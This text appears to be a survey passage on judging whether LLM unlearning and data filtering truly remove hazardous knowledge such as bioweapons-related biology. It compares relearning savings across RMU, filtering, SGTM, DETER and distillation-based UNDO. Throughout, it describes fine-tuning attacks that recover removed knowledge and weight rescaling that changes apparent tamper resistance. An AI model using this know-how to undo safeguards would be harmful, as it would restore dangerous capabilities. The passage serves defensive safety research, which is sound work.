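*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) argues that fine-tuning tests can put the removed information back into the model. Even training on retain data can do this, because the retain and forget sets are rarely as independent as the tests require. A damaged model's score can also rise simply because the model starts writing well-formed answers again.

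Let N be the amount of training that a never-exposed model needs to reach a chosen score, and U the amount that the unlearned model needs on the same text. Ebbinghaus's measure of savings then becomes

(N − U)/N = 1 − U/N.

Zero savings mean the unlearned model has no head start, and positive savings are evidence of a trace. Negative savings mean the unlearned model is harder to teach than a model that never learned. The two models should also be about equally good at everything else, because damage can raise U and hide a trace, as it may have done in the collapsed TRIAGE models.

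In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained models with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and then fine-tuned them on text that was half biology. A model that had learned biology and unlearned it with RMU needed 50 steps, or 13 million biology tokens, to match the biology loss of a model trained on everything. A model trained without biology and its neighbouring subjects needed 350 steps, or 92 million tokens, so the RMU model needed 86% less training.

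An evaluator can instead give both models the same amount of training and compare how much each learns. *UNO* (2025), a study of image generators, trains an unlearned model and a retrained one for 50 steps on 20 forgotten examples, then compares how often each produces the forgotten kind of image.

### The same answers from different weights

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) made a stricter comparison in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, using models whose answers were almost identical. They trained a model with 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another of the same design on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's next-token probabilities on text in both languages, until almost no difference remained. The bilingual model now behaved like one that had never seen Korean, which is what many unlearning methods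 aim for.

When Lee and colleagues trained both models on Korean for up to 500 steps, the former bilingual model learned it much faster. Models that had learned arithmetic and then copied a model that had never seen multiplication or division also relearned those operations much faster.

They also trained a network with random starting weights to copy the English-only model. It learned Korean about as slowly as the model it had copied. All three networks had given nearly the same answers before they trained on the same Korean text, so the faster one's advantage must have come from weights that had once stored Korean. A test that compares only outputs, like the one in TOFU, can therefore pass a model with a large trace.

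### Which model is a fair comparison

A never-exposed model may still have met the names, the possible answers or the form of the question. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, separated these from knowledge of the fact itself. He taught a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model invented facts with four different histories:

| History | Example of what the model read |
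|---|---|
| Learned | Myrorak's element is zoridium |
| Control | Myrorak's registry code is R-alpha; Dalooq's element is zoridium |
| Wrong | Myrorak's element is queltrium |
| Fresh | Nothing about the fact or the thing it describes |

Zhou then trained the models on about 3,000 other facts, which made them partly forget the earlier ones. After 100 steps, he retaught the correct facts one at a time. He measured progress in log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the right answer among eight candidates. Over the first 16 updates, learned facts gained 0.177 more on average than control facts, and the advantage was clear in all three training runs. Facts paired with a wrong answer gained no more than control facts, so practice with the question alone gave no visible advantage, although interference from the wrong answer could have hidden one.

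Fresh facts took 3.7 to 4.0 updates to reach a probability of 90%. Relearning a fact took about 0.69 fewer updates than learning it after the control history, a saving of roughly 18% of the updates needed for a fresh fact. Comparing relearned facts directly with fresh ones would also have counted any benefit from having seen the names and answers before.

The 18% comes from one small model that forgot through ordinary training, so it does not predict the savings after deliberate unlearning. The learned facts also had a small advantage when relearning began, though the result held after Zhou adjusted for this. He also found that the outputs of two models with the same history but different random seeds differed by more than the margin he had planned to use for calling two histories equivalent. An evaluator therefore needs several never-exposed models to know how much N varies by chance.

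For hazardous biology, the fair comparison is a model trained on ordinary virology but not on the weapons-related papers. An unlearned model would relearn the hazardous material faster than a model trained on no biology would learn it, partly because of the ordinary virology that unlearning was supposed to preserve.

### Models trained on filtered data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological weapons. They had a language model extract key terms from the WMDP forget-set papers. Their strong filter removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main training set and 9.4% of those in a smaller, higher-quality set used at the end of training. A weaker filter passed the flagged documents in the smaller set to a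 classifier, which restored about half of them. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of papers on the removed subject, over ten times as much as earlier safeguards added after training had withstood. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not raise their hazardous-biology scores, because they had no suppressed knowledge to recover. The same fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that redirects a model's activations on harmful text.

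O'Brien and colleagues replaced the removed text with further training on what remained, and found no loss of unrelated abilities. But a filtered model could still answer a hazardous question if the prompt included a passage with the answer. Developers of biological models also use filtering already. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the training data of Evo 2, a genome model, exclude viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes plants and animals.

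Filtering out whole documents misses relevant sentences in documents about other topics. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore filtered individual tokens, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. A classifier marked the medical tokens. In one version, the model could read the marked tokens but was not trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaced them.

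With 1.8 billion weights, the model trained with placeholders predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the compute. For document filtering, the figure was about a 30th. Rathi and Radford then fine-tuned the models on medical papers until they matched the unfiltered model:

| Never-exposed model | Fine-tuning tokens needed, relative to the RMU model | Implied savings of the RMU model |
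|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.5 times | 33% |
| Token filtering, medical tokens still readable | 3 times | 67% |
| Token filtering with placeholders | 13 times | 92% |

The same unlearned model thus appears to need either a third less work to relearn medicine or more than nine-tenths less, depending on the comparison. Comparing it with the document-filtered model understates the trace, because that model also had a head start from medical sentences in the documents that the filter kept. Comparing it with the model trained under the strictest filter may overstate the trace, because that filter can also remove ordinary knowledge that would help a model learn medicine.

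Larger models needed less fine-tuning, as a share of their original training, to regain the medical knowledge. This share fell faster with model size for RMU than for filtering, so filtering's advantage grew. Token filtering slightly lowered scores on biology questions and did not affect less closely related subjects.

Classifier errors weakened the filter considerably. Rathi and Radford's best classifier had an error rate of about 11%, and when they flipped some of its labels at random, the first few additional errors weakened the filter most. In a larger model, removing more text than the classifier would normally mark can compensate for these errors, but it makes the model worse at everything else.

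### Speed can change when knowledge does not

Two models can know exactly the same things and still learn at different speeds. Suppose a model's outputs depend on two weights, a and b, only through their product. Multiplying a by 4 and dividing b by 4 leaves every output as it was. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the product, then a gradient step of size η changes the product by about

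−η · g · (a² + b²).

With a = b = 1, the bracket is 2. With a = 4 and b = 1/4, it is about 16, so the same step moves the product about eight times as far.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) applied this kind of rescaling to the models from *Deep Ignorance*, then trained each model on hazardous-biology questions for 293 steps.

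| Model | Steps to 60% accuracy on the training questions (median) | Final accuracy on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 125 | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 150 | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 125 | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 225 | 42.7% |

Rosati and colleagues' comparison shows that slow relearning alone is poor evidence that knowledge is absent. They go further and conclude that the filtered model's apparent resistance is an artefact of how its weights are scaled, but their table does not establish this. On questions outside the training set, the rescaled filtered model was still six points below the original unfiltered one, though that difference is uncertain because each model had only three runs, with a standard deviation of up to five points. The comparison also gave only the filtered model a scaling that sped up its learning.

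After a much smaller language model unlearned a task, it took over three times as long to relearn it as a model that had never trained on the task took to learn it, so the savings by the formula were negative. In one run, Rosati and colleagues rescaled the unlearned model without changing its answers. It then relearned the task faster than the other model, at its original scale, had learned it.

A model with no knowledge of a task may also learn it almost immediately. Suppose the right answer is always the input x, which is 1 or −1, and the model outputs ax, with a starting at 0. The output is then always zero, so it contains no information about the answer. But one gradient step of size 1 on the squared error (with the usual factor of a half) sets a to 1 and makes every answer correct. A large model that was never trained on text about a subject may similarly have most of the features it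 needs to learn it.

Using identical training settings for both models is therefore not enough. An evaluator should look for the fastest way to teach each one. Lee and colleagues tried several learning rates and kept the most successful, and Rathi and Radford chose the best learning rate for each model. But changing the learning rate speeds up or slows down training for all the weights together, so it cannot undo every rescaling.

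### Storing the knowledge where a developer can delete it

Filtering the training data keeps a model from learning the unwanted knowledge. Selective gradient masking (SGTM), a method from Shilov and colleagues, instead lets the model train on text containing that knowledge but directs what it learns from it into weights that the developer later deletes. Wybitul and colleagues used the same idea to vary how separately their models stored knowledge of biology.

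In the Wikipedia experiment, SGTM worked as follows:

1. In each layer, Shilov and colleagues reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in the other main component for biology.
2. For articles labelled as biology, the training program computed all the gradients as usual, then set those for the unreserved weights to zero. These articles could change only the reserved weights.
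3. For a tenth of the other articles, it switched the reserved weights off, so that the model learned to manage without them.
4. On all remaining articles, the model trained normally.
5. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

The resulting model needed 350 fine-tuning steps to regain the lost biology, the same number as the strictly filtered model and seven times as many as the RMU model. Shilov and colleagues express the damage to other subjects as a compute penalty. A penalty of 38% means that a model trained on everything would have reached the same loss with 38% less compute.

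| Method | Steps to regain biology | Penalty on medicine, chemistry and earth science | Penalty on general subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter, removing only biology | 325 | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter, also removing the three neighbouring subjects | 350 | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 350 | 38% | 5% |

The negative penalties arise because the filtered models used the freed compute to train on more text about general subjects. SGTM avoided most of the trace that RMU left, but it harmed performance on neighbouring subjects more than five times as much as the weak filter did. The weak filter also harmed performance on those subjects slightly, because biology articles help a model learn medicine.

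SGTM's slightly worse general performance may account for part of its resistance to relearning. Shilov and colleagues also fine-tuned models trained on filtered data, whose training they had stopped early to match the SGTM model's general loss. In the later stages of fine-tuning, the SGTM model relearned at about the same rate as the weakly filtered model.

SGTM's main advantage is that it tolerates missing labels. Once the labelled articles have trained the model to process biology with the reserved weights, unlabelled biology text mostly changes those weights too. Shilov and colleagues tested this by removing Spanish from a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the removal, the model performed about as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of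 the unlabelled amount. A filter using the same labels would have left all 144 million tokens in the training data. This leakage also shrank as the models grew from 8 to 64 million weights, though these are tiny by current standards.

In the Wikipedia experiment, the model was poor at biology even before the deletion, with a compute penalty of 85%, because so few weights could learn from the biology articles. That version would therefore be less useful to a developer who wanted to keep it for trusted users. Loosening the restrictions and reserving more neurons reduced the penalty to 30%, but the penalty on biology after deletion also fell, from 99% to 88%.

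### Harder to teach than a model that never learned

O'Brien and colleagues tried to go beyond ignorance by adding false documents about hazardous biology to the training data. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, had more success with gradient ascent, which they applied during the original training instead of afterwards. Like Rathi and Radford, they used medicine as the unwanted subject:

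1. A classifier ranks the training documents by medical content. The developer removes the highest-ranked ones until they make up 20% of all tokens.
2. The model trains normally on the rest.
3. After every 50 ordinary steps, it takes one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents, those that make up the top 5% of tokens. This step uses five times the current learning rate, or three times in the largest model.
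4. The optimiser, which chooses each step partly from averages of past gradients, keeps separate averages for the two kinds of step.

Glarou and Jaggi then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model needed to match the loss of an unfiltered model. The table also shows how much higher each model's loss was than the unfiltered model's on questions about biology, the closest subject they wanted to keep.

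| Model weights | Tokens needed after filtering | Tokens needed with DETER | Ratio | Rise in biology loss, filtering | Rise in biology loss, DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.39 million | 3.1 | 0.49 | 1.01 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4.1 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 13.5 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20.4 | 0.44 | 0.59 |

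As the models got larger, the resistance grew and the extra harm to biology performance shrank. Loss on general text was at most 0.04 above the unfiltered model's. The resistance is still low in absolute terms, since 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the largest model's training data.

Compared with the filtered model, the largest DETER model has savings of about −1,900%. It cannot have less than no medical knowledge, so the figure must reflect how the weights respond to training. Subtracting a pattern twice from a Hopfield network has a comparable effect. DETER's resistance does not count as a trace, since it makes the knowledge harder to recover, but the model still differs from one that was never trained on medical text. That difference is useful to a developer worried about misuse, but it means the model does not meet a definition of unlearning that requires a match with retraining.

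It also complicates the savings test. If a model has kept some of the removed knowledge but its weights also make relearning harder, the two effects can cancel, and the test may show no savings. This matters less for DETER, where the filter had already removed most of the medical text. Glarou and Jaggi suspect that without the filter, a larger model might have room to store the medical knowledge and also learn to suppress it.

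The DETER models began fine-tuning with a higher medical loss than the filtered models, but that does not explain why they learned slowly. Glarou and Jaggi also applied RMU to the filtered models. At the largest size, this raised the loss on medical questions even more than DETER did, yet the model needed only 1.5 times as many tokens as the model that had only been filtered. Unlike the RMU models in the other studies, this one had little medical knowledge for RMU to hide, so it did not learn faster than the filtered model. Glarou and Jaggi used the learning rate and schedule with which each model learned fastest. It is not known whether the DETER models would still learn more slowly than the filtered ones if their weights were rescaled.

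The separate averages in step 4 mattered a great deal. In one comparison at 113 million weights, sharing them raised the loss on medical text by 13.83 instead of 0.75. Nearly all of the additional loss disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning, so it was not a sign of more thorough removal. Sharing the averages also raised the loss on biology text by 14.13 instead of 0.75.

Labelling errors can harm a DETER model in two ways. Medical documents that the classifier misses stay in ordinary training, and harmless documents that it wrongly ranks as highly medical become targets for gradient ascent. Glarou and Jaggi did not vary the classifier's quality, so the size of either effect is unknown.

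### Copying an unlearned model into new weights

Filtering, SGTM and DETER all require a developer to choose the unwanted knowledge before training. For a model that already exists, Lee and colleagues suggest unlearning followed by distillation, which trains a new network to reproduce the unlearned model's outputs. The new network has never stored the removed knowledge, and the outputs it learns from no longer display it, so it should learn only the useful abilities.

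"Distillation Robustifies Unlearning" applied three unlearning methods, including RMU, to models that knew Korean or arithmetic, then trained new models to copy the unlearned ones' outputs. The copies were much slower to relearn than the unlearned originals, and in some cases almost as slow as a model trained on filtered data. The quality of a copy depended on how well the unlearning had worked. After RMU, the arithmetic model still answered 6.8% of multiplication and division problems correctly, and it scored only 62% on addition and subtraction. With a method that made the model's answers to the unwanted problems as uncertain as possible, those scores were 1.3% and 80%, and the copy was harder to reteach.

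Training a new network costs nearly as much as training the original. Lee and colleagues therefore also tried damaging the unlearned model's weights and then repairing them by distillation, a procedure they call UNDO. The damaged weights are

(1 − α) · (unlearned weights) + αβ · (random weights),

where α runs from 0 to 1 and β sets the size of the noise. With α = 0, nothing changes, and with α = β = 1, the network starts afresh. A larger α made relearning slower and the repair more expensive. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as perfect filtering did, with 60% to 80% of the compute. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires a decision about every document.

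The results were less favourable on real hazardous knowledge. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO with α = 0.25 to Gemma-2-2B, an existing model with about two billion weights. UNDO slowed the relearning of WMDP biology and cybersecurity but lowered MMLU scores by 4.88% on average, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the short repair, which used only 0.015% as much text as the original training. A longer repair might restore more general knowledge, but it would not restore ordinary biology that the unlearning step had damaged, because the network learns from the damaged model's answers during repair.
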